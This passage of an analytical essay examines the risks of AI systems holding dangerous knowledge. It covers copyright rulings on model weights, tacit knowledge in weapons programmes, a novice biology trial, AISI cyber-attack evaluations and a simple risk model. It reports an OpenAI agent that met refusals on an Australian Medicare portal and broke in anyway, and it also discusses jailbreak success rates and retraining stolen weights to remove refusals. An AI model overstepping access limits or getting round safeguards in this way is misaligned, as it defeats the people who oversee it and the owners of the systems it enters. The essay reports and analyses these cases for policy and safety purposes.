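He is right that the old rules fit badly, but an agency could draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If it can't delete a document from a model, it should decide before training whether it may keep the information indefinitely. If everyone who uses a model shares the same weights, the agency has reason to be careful about who uses it, which was Mehta's concern about a single model for the whole Pentagon.

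Feldman also claims that a properly designed model can't reproduce specific training records on demand. He is right about many documents, but the experiments on books show that ordinary commercial models sometimes can. The same model can therefore store some documents and only learn from others.

He cites some of this research and answers that agencies can combine several safeguards, though none is perfect. One of them, differential privacy, adds random noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the weights. This reduces what the model keeps, but less so if the same fact appears in many records. An output filter blocks an answer after the model has produced it, so the information stays in the weights for anyone who steals the file or switches off the filter.

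The main weakness in judging a model by what its users see is that a filter offers little protection against a later government that controls it. Retention limits exist partly because such a government may use old records in ways the present one would not, a danger Bostrom illustrated with a database on citizens. The proposed exemption would also be hard to administer, because a model that fails one extraction test may pass another. A fairer version might require agencies to test for facts as well as wording, and to treat the weights as sensitive if the tests find either.

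### Do the weights contain copies?

Courts in Munich and London gave apparently opposite answers about what model weights are, within a week of each other in November 2025. Both cases were about copyright, so neither decides whether a company possesses a defence secret.

In the German case, GEMA, an organisation that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them in response to simple prompts. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court held that the models contained the lyrics, because the lyrics were too long for the match to plausibly be a coincidence. Since European copyright law covers copies in any form, the court found it irrelevant that the models held the lyrics as probabilities spread across their weights, as long as someone could make the words perceptible again.

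OpenAI argued that an exception for text and data mining protected it. The court accepted that the exception lets developers copy works while preparing to analyse them, but held that it doesn't cover a lasting copy in the model, which goes beyond analysis. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, since it had chosen the training data and users had typed only simple requests. The ruling was open to appeal.

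The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty Images, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of training it on millions of Getty's photographs. During the trial Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that this had happened in the UK. It then had to argue that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument on 4 November. She accepted that something intangible, such as a file, can be an infringing copy, but held that it must contain a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored one. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

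The Munich and London findings could both be right, since models memorise some works and not others. The Munich court had outputs that matched the songs almost word for word, while the London court had no comparable evidence and the case proceeded on the basis that the model did not store the photographs. If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce particular photographs, Mrs Justice Smith would have faced a harder question.

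In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board considered when a model trained on personal data is anonymous and therefore outside data protection law. The Hamburg data protection authority had argued a few months earlier that language models don't store personal data at all. The Board rejected any general answer and told national regulators to assess each model individually. A model is anonymous only if two risks are both insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data by asking it questions. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

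The Board's test covers thieves and investigators as well as ordinary users, so it avoids the main weakness in Feldman's proposal. It also affects training, because a regulator can order a developer that used personal data unlawfully to delete the data or, in some cases, the whole model. Feldman thinks rules that could require deleting a model over one document make no sense, but the Board treats such a deletion as a possible remedy, subject to proportionality.

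Suppose a developer trains a model on two internal memos about an official's health. One leaked and appears on thousands of websites, and the model can recite it. The other appeared once and left no detectable trace in the model. Under the Board's test, the first memo alone is enough to bring the model within data protection law. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the model would contain a copy of the first memo, if copyright protects it, but there would be no basis for finding a copy of the second. An American agency that bought the model would generally not have collected either memo until someone saved an answer.

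### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information that its owner had not made public, though the information turned out to be nearly harmless. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation, without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

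The portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent broke in. OpenAI later told the agency running the portal that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the non-public material included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

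Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the portal "non-sensitive" and the intrusion "obviously unacceptable". His deputy, Richard Marles, said the impact was relatively minor but the entry was unauthorised. Both objected to how the agent got the information. Albanese said it had met blocks and found a way round them. Nobody would have objected to the agent reading the same statistics and file names if the portal had published them.

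The government was nearly as angry about the delay. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching what it described as billions of past evaluation and training runs. It emailed the agency on 10 September, at an inbox meant for tips from the public. By then the intrusion had gone unreported for almost three months, and Albanese acknowledged that Australia's own systems had not detected it (*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, Cyprus Mail, 2026).

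It was less clear that anyone had committed a crime. Marles said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The news aggregator HeadTopics later reported in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* that the agent had broken no current law. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

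The wording of the existing offence may explain the difficulty. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend. The agent had received the refusals, but the law does not recognise it as a person with knowledge or intentions.

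On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, without publishing the review's findings. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, as Reuters reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The recommendation's more cautious wording, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. Ministers plan to introduce a bill in 2027 and set up a regulator that can impose penalties.

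They are also considering a new offence of failure to prevent. A company would commit it if its model engaged in harmful activity and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it, according to a BBC report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV in *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone at the company meant the model to break in. They would still need to show harmful activity, and a court might have to decide whether reading a list of file names is harmful enough.

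## How far does knowledge alone take anyone towards causing harm?

The file names that OpenAI's agent read on the Medicare portal were of little use to anyone. A weapon design, a way of breaking into computers and a war plan are all more dangerous, but the people who have them need very different things before they can do harm.

| Kind of knowledge | What else a holder needs | What an AI system could do with it unaided | How long it stays useful |
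|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for making biological or nuclear weapons | Materials, equipment, practised skill and usually a team | Explain them. People still have to do most of the physical work | Often decades |
| Methods for attacking computers | A computer, and a target with the right weakness | Explain them or carry them out | Until the target's owner fixes the weakness |
| Defence plans | Someone able to act on them in time | Pass them on | Until their owner carries them out or changes them |

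### What a stolen bomb design was worth

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the United States was about to test. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, Stalin gave their work top priority, and they set out to copy the design. Copying it took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

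MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used histories like this one and the recollections of weapon designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building a bomb. In a newspaper summary of the paper, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared this knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle. Most people can ride, but few could explain how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride by giving them a long list of instructions.

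Some of the physicists who started the wartime atomic bomb project expected designing the bomb to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos for that reason. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Skill that exists only in people can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore argued that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons, and the last designers trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". The physics textbooks would survive, but a later government would have to repeat much of the original process of invention.

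The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because producing plutonium in a country devastated by war also took a massive effort. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes a case that better separates design from materials. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan the blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two. If the reports are right, having both seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb.

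Dennis also describes the early failures of the Livermore laboratory, which later ran the Nth Country Experiment. Its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two test devices fizzled, and one explosion left its test tower standing. However, the team had insisted on novel materials and techniques, so inexperience was not the only cause.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme. It makes the programme fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to notice and respond. This fits the evidence better than the idea that a programme can't succeed without tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

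Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, reports that Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information to build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but many of their centrifuges destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault to a small habit of the technicians who assembled the machines. This probably delayed the work by some weeks, after which they carried on.

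### Why is biology harder than the instructions suggest?

Expertise is a larger share of the difficulty of making a biological weapon than a nuclear one, because a biological weapon needs no enrichment plant. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past programmes, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. She found that gathering the relevant information and experts didn't guarantee success. Success also depended on how managers organised the work and whether staff learned from one another.

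Secrecy made this harder, because people in a covert programme can't freely share what they know. Living organisms also behave unpredictably. Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, explains that they are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them. A procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another for reasons nobody wrote down.

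An AI assistant might make secrecy easier, since one person could consult it about several fields without recruiting a specialist in each. But in an interview that George Mason University (2024) summarised, Ouagrham-Gormley argued that new technologies, including AI, don't remove the barrier because they create problems that take new expertise to solve.

### Could a model put the missing skill into words?

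MacKenzie and Spinardi defined tacit knowledge, in a passage that Carrigan quotes, as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters greatly for a language model. A model can't learn a skill from text or teach it in conversation if nobody can put the skill into words, but if people could describe it and rarely bother, a model might piece the description together from thousands of manuals and forum posts.

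In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that people can describe most of what matters. They break technical success into elements, such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, and claim that a model can give useful guidance on each. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, points out that on this view a skill stops being tacit once someone puts it into words.

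Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned difficult chemistry largely from the internet. His notes describe choosing between alternatives and repeatedly dealing with unexpected problems, which is the kind of judgement that tacit knowledge should supply. Brent and McKelvey claim that his work was more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory.

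They also held conversations with three 2024 models, from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. An earlier draft, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), also said that the companies' tests do not account for how much a model could help already skilled people.

One man's success shows that an untrained person can master a complex procedure alone, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Chemicals also behave more predictably than living cells, which is much of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. The conversations are evidence that models could supply the explicit part of the work. They can't show how often a novice who read the same answers would succeed.

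Better equipment can also get people around the barrier. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and users now need only learn to operate it. A task that once took years of practice may therefore later take an afternoon's training, so judging by historical weapons programmes can overstate the difficulty for people today.

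### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly gave 77 participants access to both language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

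The participants worked for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, without using a dangerous virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but gave them no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The assessors didn't know which group had produced the results.

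The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

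So few people finished that the main comparison could have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they actually saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore ran another analysis after seeing the data, combining evidence from all five tasks while allowing for differences in difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely, so the interval includes a slight hindrance as well as a large benefit. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

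For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in every 1,000 novices completed all three with the internet alone, as in the trial, models would raise that number to about 87, with a range from 46 to 155. The researchers chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. It is still reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices many times more successful.

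The trial is much weaker evidence about newer models. It ran from June to August 2025, and participants got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. As of early October 2026, no comparable trial with that year's models appears to be public.

### Why do models do so well on written tests?

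Researchers often measure biological knowledge with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions that virologists wrote and reviewed. The questions cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Of these questions, 172 require images. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), human experts answered only 21.1% of the text-only questions correctly.

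Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperform experts on biology tests of this kind. The experts' own scores are low, which makes the comparison less alarming than it sounds. A virologist who gets four out of five such questions wrong can still run a laboratory, because they can learn from a failed experiment and try again.

The questions in a written test also come from experts, so they already contain the right technical terms and relevant details. A novice whose cell culture is dying may not know which details matter, so they may ask a vague question and get a vague answer. They may also fail to notice when the answer is wrong. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, who had doctorates, had the same trouble using a library.

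The trial's records show that models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Using a model more didn't make someone more likely to succeed at the cell task.

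Some of the difficulty came from things that are hard to explain in text, such as what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Models can analyze photographs of a dish, but 40% of the people who had models never uploaded an image. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

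The tests and the trial are compatible because the tests measure what a model can answer when an expert asks the question, while the trial measured what beginners could do with the answers. Better training in how to use models, or a model that asks for a photograph before giving advice, might narrow the gap.

People who already have laboratory skills face a much smaller gap, since they have the tacit knowledge that the model lacks. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that a less capable model, Sonnet 5, would give limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but was uncertain how far it might speed up those with existing expertise. These are a developer's judgements about its own products and are less direct evidence than a trial, but they cover people with laboratory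 skills, a group that Hong and colleagues didn't study.

### What remains after someone has the method?

Hong and colleagues also supplied a laboratory and materials, which a would-be attacker would have to find. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues more broadly that information is only one part of the chain that leads to an attack, and that no harm follows until somebody physically makes, tests and releases something. It concludes that the models then available did not meaningfully add to the risk from the internet.

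*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced questions for measuring hazardous knowledge in models, gives three reasons to worry about knowledge even if materials and equipment are the main obstacle. Automation and outsourcing may make laboratory work easier to buy. Some knowledge helps people get past these obstacles. And a person who overcomes them could do more damage if they know about more dangerous agents.

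All three are reasonable, but they support different precautions. If the obstacle is equipment, suppliers can check their customers, whatever those customers have learned from a model. If a model has information about how to avoid those checks, that information deserves more protection than a general account of virology. A risk estimate based only on how many questions a model answers correctly would give both kinds of information the same weight.

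### When one system has both the knowledge and the means

A language model attacking a computer doesn't need to do any physical work. It writes a command, the computer runs it, and the result comes back as text. If the command fails, the model can read the error message and try something else within seconds. A person learning to grow cells may wait days to find out that a step has failed, and a model advising them finds out only if they describe it. In computing, therefore, a model can get some of the practice that builds tacit knowledge while doing the job.

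The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to measure how far AI models can get through a cyberattack. The full attack takes 32 steps, from finding out what is on the network to taking complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

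About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

In a long attack, a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would finish about three attempts in ten (0.963³² ≈ 0.3), and one with a 98.4% chance would finish about six in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty, and ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons, but a modest gain in reliability could plausibly account for the change between April and May.

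AISI's simulations were easier than many real targets. The models began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones. Real systems can be weakly defended too, and the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal did so without anyone directing it to.

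Someone using a capable model's knowledge of hacking still has to supply a target, a way in and enough computing power. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. None of this resembles the months of practice that the novices needed in the laboratory. The main obstacle is the target's security, which its owner can improve by installing updates and watching for intruders.

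### What can an adversary do with a plan?

A defence plan can be useful to an opponent without any special skill, because they may already have the forces to exploit it. Bostrom treats national security as the standard setting for an enemy hazard. He lists camouflage alongside counter-intelligence as a precaution, since the position of troops in a field is information too, and mentions that spies may steal the blueprints of new weapons. An enemy who learns where the troops are can fire at once, whereas one who steals blueprints still has to build the weapon, as with the bomb design that Fuchs passed on.

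The Battle of Midway in June 1942 shows how valuable it can be to know an opponent's plan, even when that knowledge is only inferred. American naval codebreakers at Pearl Harbor, led by Joseph Rochefort, could read parts of Japanese naval messages, which described a coming attack on a place code-named AF. Rochefort's team thought AF was the American base at Midway, a small atoll in the Pacific, but analysts in Washington were not convinced.

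To check whether AF meant Midway, the codebreakers had the base there report by unencrypted radio that its equipment for making fresh water had broken down. The Japanese soon sent a message that AF was short of water. The Americans also worked out roughly when the attack would come, and Admiral Chester Nimitz sent three aircraft carriers to wait near Midway. Japan lost all four carriers it had sent against the atoll, and the United States lost one.

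The conclusion was valuable because Rochefort's team had tested it and Nimitz had carriers to send. The battle also involved a good deal of luck. A year earlier, decoded messages had given the Allied commander on Crete detailed warning of a German airborne invasion, and he still lost the island.

A secret plan is most dangerous in the hands of a state or an armed group that can already act on it, because such a recipient needs little more than the knowledge itself to cause harm. An AI system that had inferred the plan could reveal it in one sentence. The recipient would not have to order materials or practise a technique, so the police or a supplier would have no later chance to intervene. Unlike a fact of physics or biology, a plan can still be changed, but its owner must first discover that someone else knows it.

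## If a system never acts on what it knows, is there still a risk?

Suppose an AI system working for a shipping company has inferred how a country plans to defend one of its ports. The system never mentions or uses the plan, and ten years later nothing has happened. People would disagree about whether the system was never dangerous or the country was lucky that nothing happened.

### The case that knowledge is inert

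Millions of people have dangerous knowledge and never hurt anyone with it, and few people would want them to forget it. An anaesthetist knows which doses stop a patient's breathing and routinely gives doses close to those. A chemistry librarian can find out how explosives work faster than most people. Weapons inspectors have to know what a hidden weapons programme looks like to recognise one.

On this view, whether someone does harm depends on their character and opportunity. An anaesthetist knows how to kill a patient but doesn't want to, and a hospital that counts its drugs makes it harder to try. Because knowledge is a poor predictor of who will do harm, governments should concentrate on people's intentions and their access to materials.

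Even cases in which trusted experts became killers partly support this view. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, was convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, and a public inquiry later concluded that he had killed more than 200. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. Thousands of other doctors knew what Shipman knew, but unlike them he wanted to kill, and he had the drugs to do it.

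Ignorance also has drawbacks. Bostrom begins his catalogue of information hazards by noting a widespread presumption in favour of knowledge. He treats cases of deliberate ignorance, such as those of jurors or patients in a drug trial, as exceptions. A system that knew nothing about poisons couldn't warn a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If knowledge does no harm until someone uses it, anyone who wants another exception should have to justify it.

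### The case that holding knowledge is already a risk

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, so a thief who copies the weights file gets everything the model has learned. The thief can then retrain the copy to answer questions that the original would refuse. The original may behave perfectly, and its owner may never discover the theft.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It recommends that developers of models able to help with chemical or biological weapons make a strong case that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Harm by either route would not require the model to act on its own initiative. For systems that could automate the work of top research teams, the policy also considers malicious insiders and recommends controls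 that would apply even to the chief executive.

People ask models for dangerous help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. According to the broadcaster WDBO, some unnamed users had tried to get help with research that could have led to biological weapons. These cases are poor evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because a company can count only the attempts it notices.

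The barriers around a model can also fail while its knowledge stays the same. Anthropic uses filters, separate from the model, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in this filtering, which the company disclosed in August 2026. The contractors may have had no interest in weapons, but their chats lacked one of the company's main precautions.

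Holding sensitive material also becomes riskier over time. A file keeps its contents for as long as someone stores a copy, whereas people forget, retire and die. During that time, the company that owns the model may be sold, or its engineers may retrain the model and change its aims without removing its knowledge.

A system that works out a secret also creates something new to steal. Bostrom thinks military research can strengthen an enemy in this way. If a system works out a port's defense plan, for example, the port's defenders can't guard that second copy if they don't know it exists, however well they guard their own.

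### What the developers of Apertus tested

Some developers state the second view plainly. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, which describes the current version of the Swiss open-weight large language model (LLM), Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write that some military knowledge could help terrorists prepare attacks on civilians. They say this makes "the existence of such knowledge within LLMs inherently problematic".

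Developers who publish their models' weights have particular reason to worry about what a model knows, because anyone can alter a downloaded copy so that it stops refusing requests. Xu and colleagues therefore tested their models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion weights, both in the form they planned to release and in altered versions that no longer refused. They asked questions in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

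In the cases they tried, neither version gave any useful military or dual-use information (information with both peaceful and harmful uses). They also asked about weapons an attacker might make at home, a category that excluded biological and nuclear weapons. The altered versions produced realistic-looking recipes, but none contained enough information to work from alone or added anything to what is already on the web. An outside security company, Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, found the models of limited use for hacking and well behind other common open-weight models.

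The models have some hazardous knowledge. On the WMDP benchmark's multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, the smaller model scored 53.5% and the larger one 56.7%. The smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but 31.5% of those that used human-written tricks to get around its refusals. Xu and colleagues say the main protection against misuse is the models' limited ability, rather than their training to behave well.

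That training made the smaller model refuse far more often but did not reduce what it knew. Between the end of the first stage of fine-tuning and the end of training, its refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% on a set of requests, most of which looked harmful but weren't. Its score on the hazardous-knowledge questions went from 51.7% to 53.4% over the same period.

The developers released both models, so in practice they didn't treat dangerous knowledge alone as enough reason to withhold a model. They asked whether the knowledge would be useful to an attacker who already had the web. That standard is more workable than "inherently problematic", which, taken literally, would count against any model that had learned from an encyclopaedia. But outsiders can't fully check how well the models met the standard, because the developers keep their detailed criteria private in case publishing them would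 help an attacker.

### How far is a model like a trusted expert?

The comparison with experts is partly right. Like an anaesthetist, a model can use the same knowledge to help or to harm, and it can refuse a request. Institutions don't rely on an expert's character alone. Hospitals lock up their drugs, some laboratories require two people present for dangerous work, and chemical weapons inspectors sign secrecy agreements. The secrecy agreements would make little sense if possessing information carried no risk. But most of the other precautions protect materials, which a model with only weapons knowledge doesn't have.

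In some ways a model is easier to supervise than a person. A developer can put a model through thousands of staged temptations before giving it more responsibility, which no hospital could do with an anaesthetist. The developer can also record every command the model gives and cut off its internet access.

The comparison is weaker for the number of people asking. A librarian might see fifty people in a day and would probably remember one who kept coming back with a slightly different question about explosives. A popular model answers millions of strangers in separate conversations. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one in twelve, a rate that an employer wouldn't accept from a human expert.

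Trying again takes an attacker very little effort. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give someone a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. The real chance should be lower, because attempts by the same person are related and OpenAI also uses filters and looks for suspicious accounts.

The people who vet experts also assume that character changes slowly, so they use years of someone's past to judge how that person will behave next year. An expert who betrays a secret risks prison and disgrace. A model doesn't face those penalties, and anyone with its weights can change its behaviour through further training. A kidnapped expert might lie or refuse to talk, but a thief can keep retraining a stolen model until it answers.

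Human expertise is also narrow. An anaesthetist seldom knows how missiles are guided, and secrecy rules build on this by limiting each person to what their job requires. A single model may have learned something about both subjects. Unless its developer removes material that its users don't need, a customer-service assistant may have the same dangerous knowledge as a research tool.

### A simple model of the risk

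A small calculation can show how much depends on the system's own behaviour. Suppose dangerous knowledge can escape or be used by several routes. Let *r*ᵢ be the probability that route *i* opens in a given year, and *s* the probability that harm follows if at least one route opens. If the routes are independent, then

yearly risk = *s* × (1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ)).

Each term (1 − *r*ᵢ) is the chance that one route stays closed. The product of these terms is the chance that all the routes stay closed, and 1 minus that product is the chance that at least one opens.

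The following numbers are invented. Each year there is a 1% chance of a leak, a 0.5% chance that someone steals the weights, a 2% chance that someone gets the knowledge by asking, and a 0.1% chance that the system uses it on its own initiative. The probability of harm after any of these is 5%. The chance that every route stays closed is then

0.99 × 0.995 × 0.98 × 0.999 ≈ 0.964,

so there is about a 3.6% chance that at least one opens. Multiplying by 5% gives a yearly risk of harm of about 0.18%, or one in 560. If nothing changes, the chance that at least one route opens over ten years is 1 − 0.964¹⁰, or about 30%. The chance of harm over the same period is a little under 2%.

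A system that never acts on what it knows removes only the last route. With these numbers, that reduces the yearly risk by less than 3%, much less than other changes would.

| Change to the invented numbers | Chance that a route opens in a year | Yearly risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.6% | 0.18% |
| The system never acts on its own initiative | 3.5% | 0.17% |
| Nobody can get the knowledge by asking | 1.6% | 0.08% |
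| The chance that the system acts on its own rises to 5% | 8.3% | 0.41% |
| Harm follows half the time | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Twenty companies independently hold the same knowledge | 52% | 2.6% |

The result about inaction depends on the 0.1% figure. If a system is quite likely to act on its own, its behaviour can add more risk than all the other routes combined.

The same arithmetic applies to people. If 1,000 experts each had an independent 0.1% chance of misusing or revealing dangerous knowledge in a year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did. A profession can therefore pose a substantial risk even when each member is very safe. Society accepts that risk from anaesthetists, for example, because it needs their skills.

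#### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Some of the risk would exist without the AI system, because people can use public sources. The added risk depends on *s* − *b*, where *b* is the chance that the same person would have succeeded with those sources. In the laboratory trial with novices, the model made success an estimated 1.32 times as likely. At that ratio, an attacker with a 5% chance of success using the model would have had about a 3.8% chance without it, and the added risk would be about 0.04% a year, roughly a quarter of the original figure.

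If the port's defence plan isn't public and no one else has inferred it, *b* is close to zero, and the system accounts for nearly all the risk.

Developers can also estimate how much risk their models add to a world that already contains other companies' systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic's August 2026 report for giving both this figure and the total risk from its models. The added-risk figure is useful but can mislead. If two companies offer models with the same dangerous knowledge, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, even though withdrawing both might change a great deal.

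#### Which assumptions matter most?

The formula uses the same *s* for every route, although a government that steals a model is likely to be much better equipped than a stranger who asks it a question. Suppose harm follows theft half the time, a successful request 1% of the time, and a leak or the system's own action 5% of the time. Theft then accounts for about three-quarters of the risk, even though it happens a quarter as often as misuse by request. A company that used these numbers instead of the original ones would shift spending from filters to guarding the weights.

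Whether the routes are independent has a limited effect on the chance that at least one opens. If they opened in the same year as often as possible, that chance would be 2%, the same as for the most likely route alone. If no two ever opened in the same year, it would be 3.6%. Any other pattern gives a figure between 2% and 3.6%.

Assuming that the numbers stay the same from year to year is a bigger simplification. A stolen copy may remain in use for years, out of reach of the developer's filters, but plans go out of date. If the port's commanders change theirs next spring, only the one-year figure matters.

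### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Whether a system acts on its own depends on what it is able to do (its capability) and what it tends to do (its propensity). AI companies made important decisions about both in 2026.

OpenAI assigns its Critical level for cybersecurity based on what a model can do. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. In tests led by experts, it had found unknown flaws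 in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The tests showed what Astra could do when asked, and OpenAI considered it safe enough to release with safeguards.

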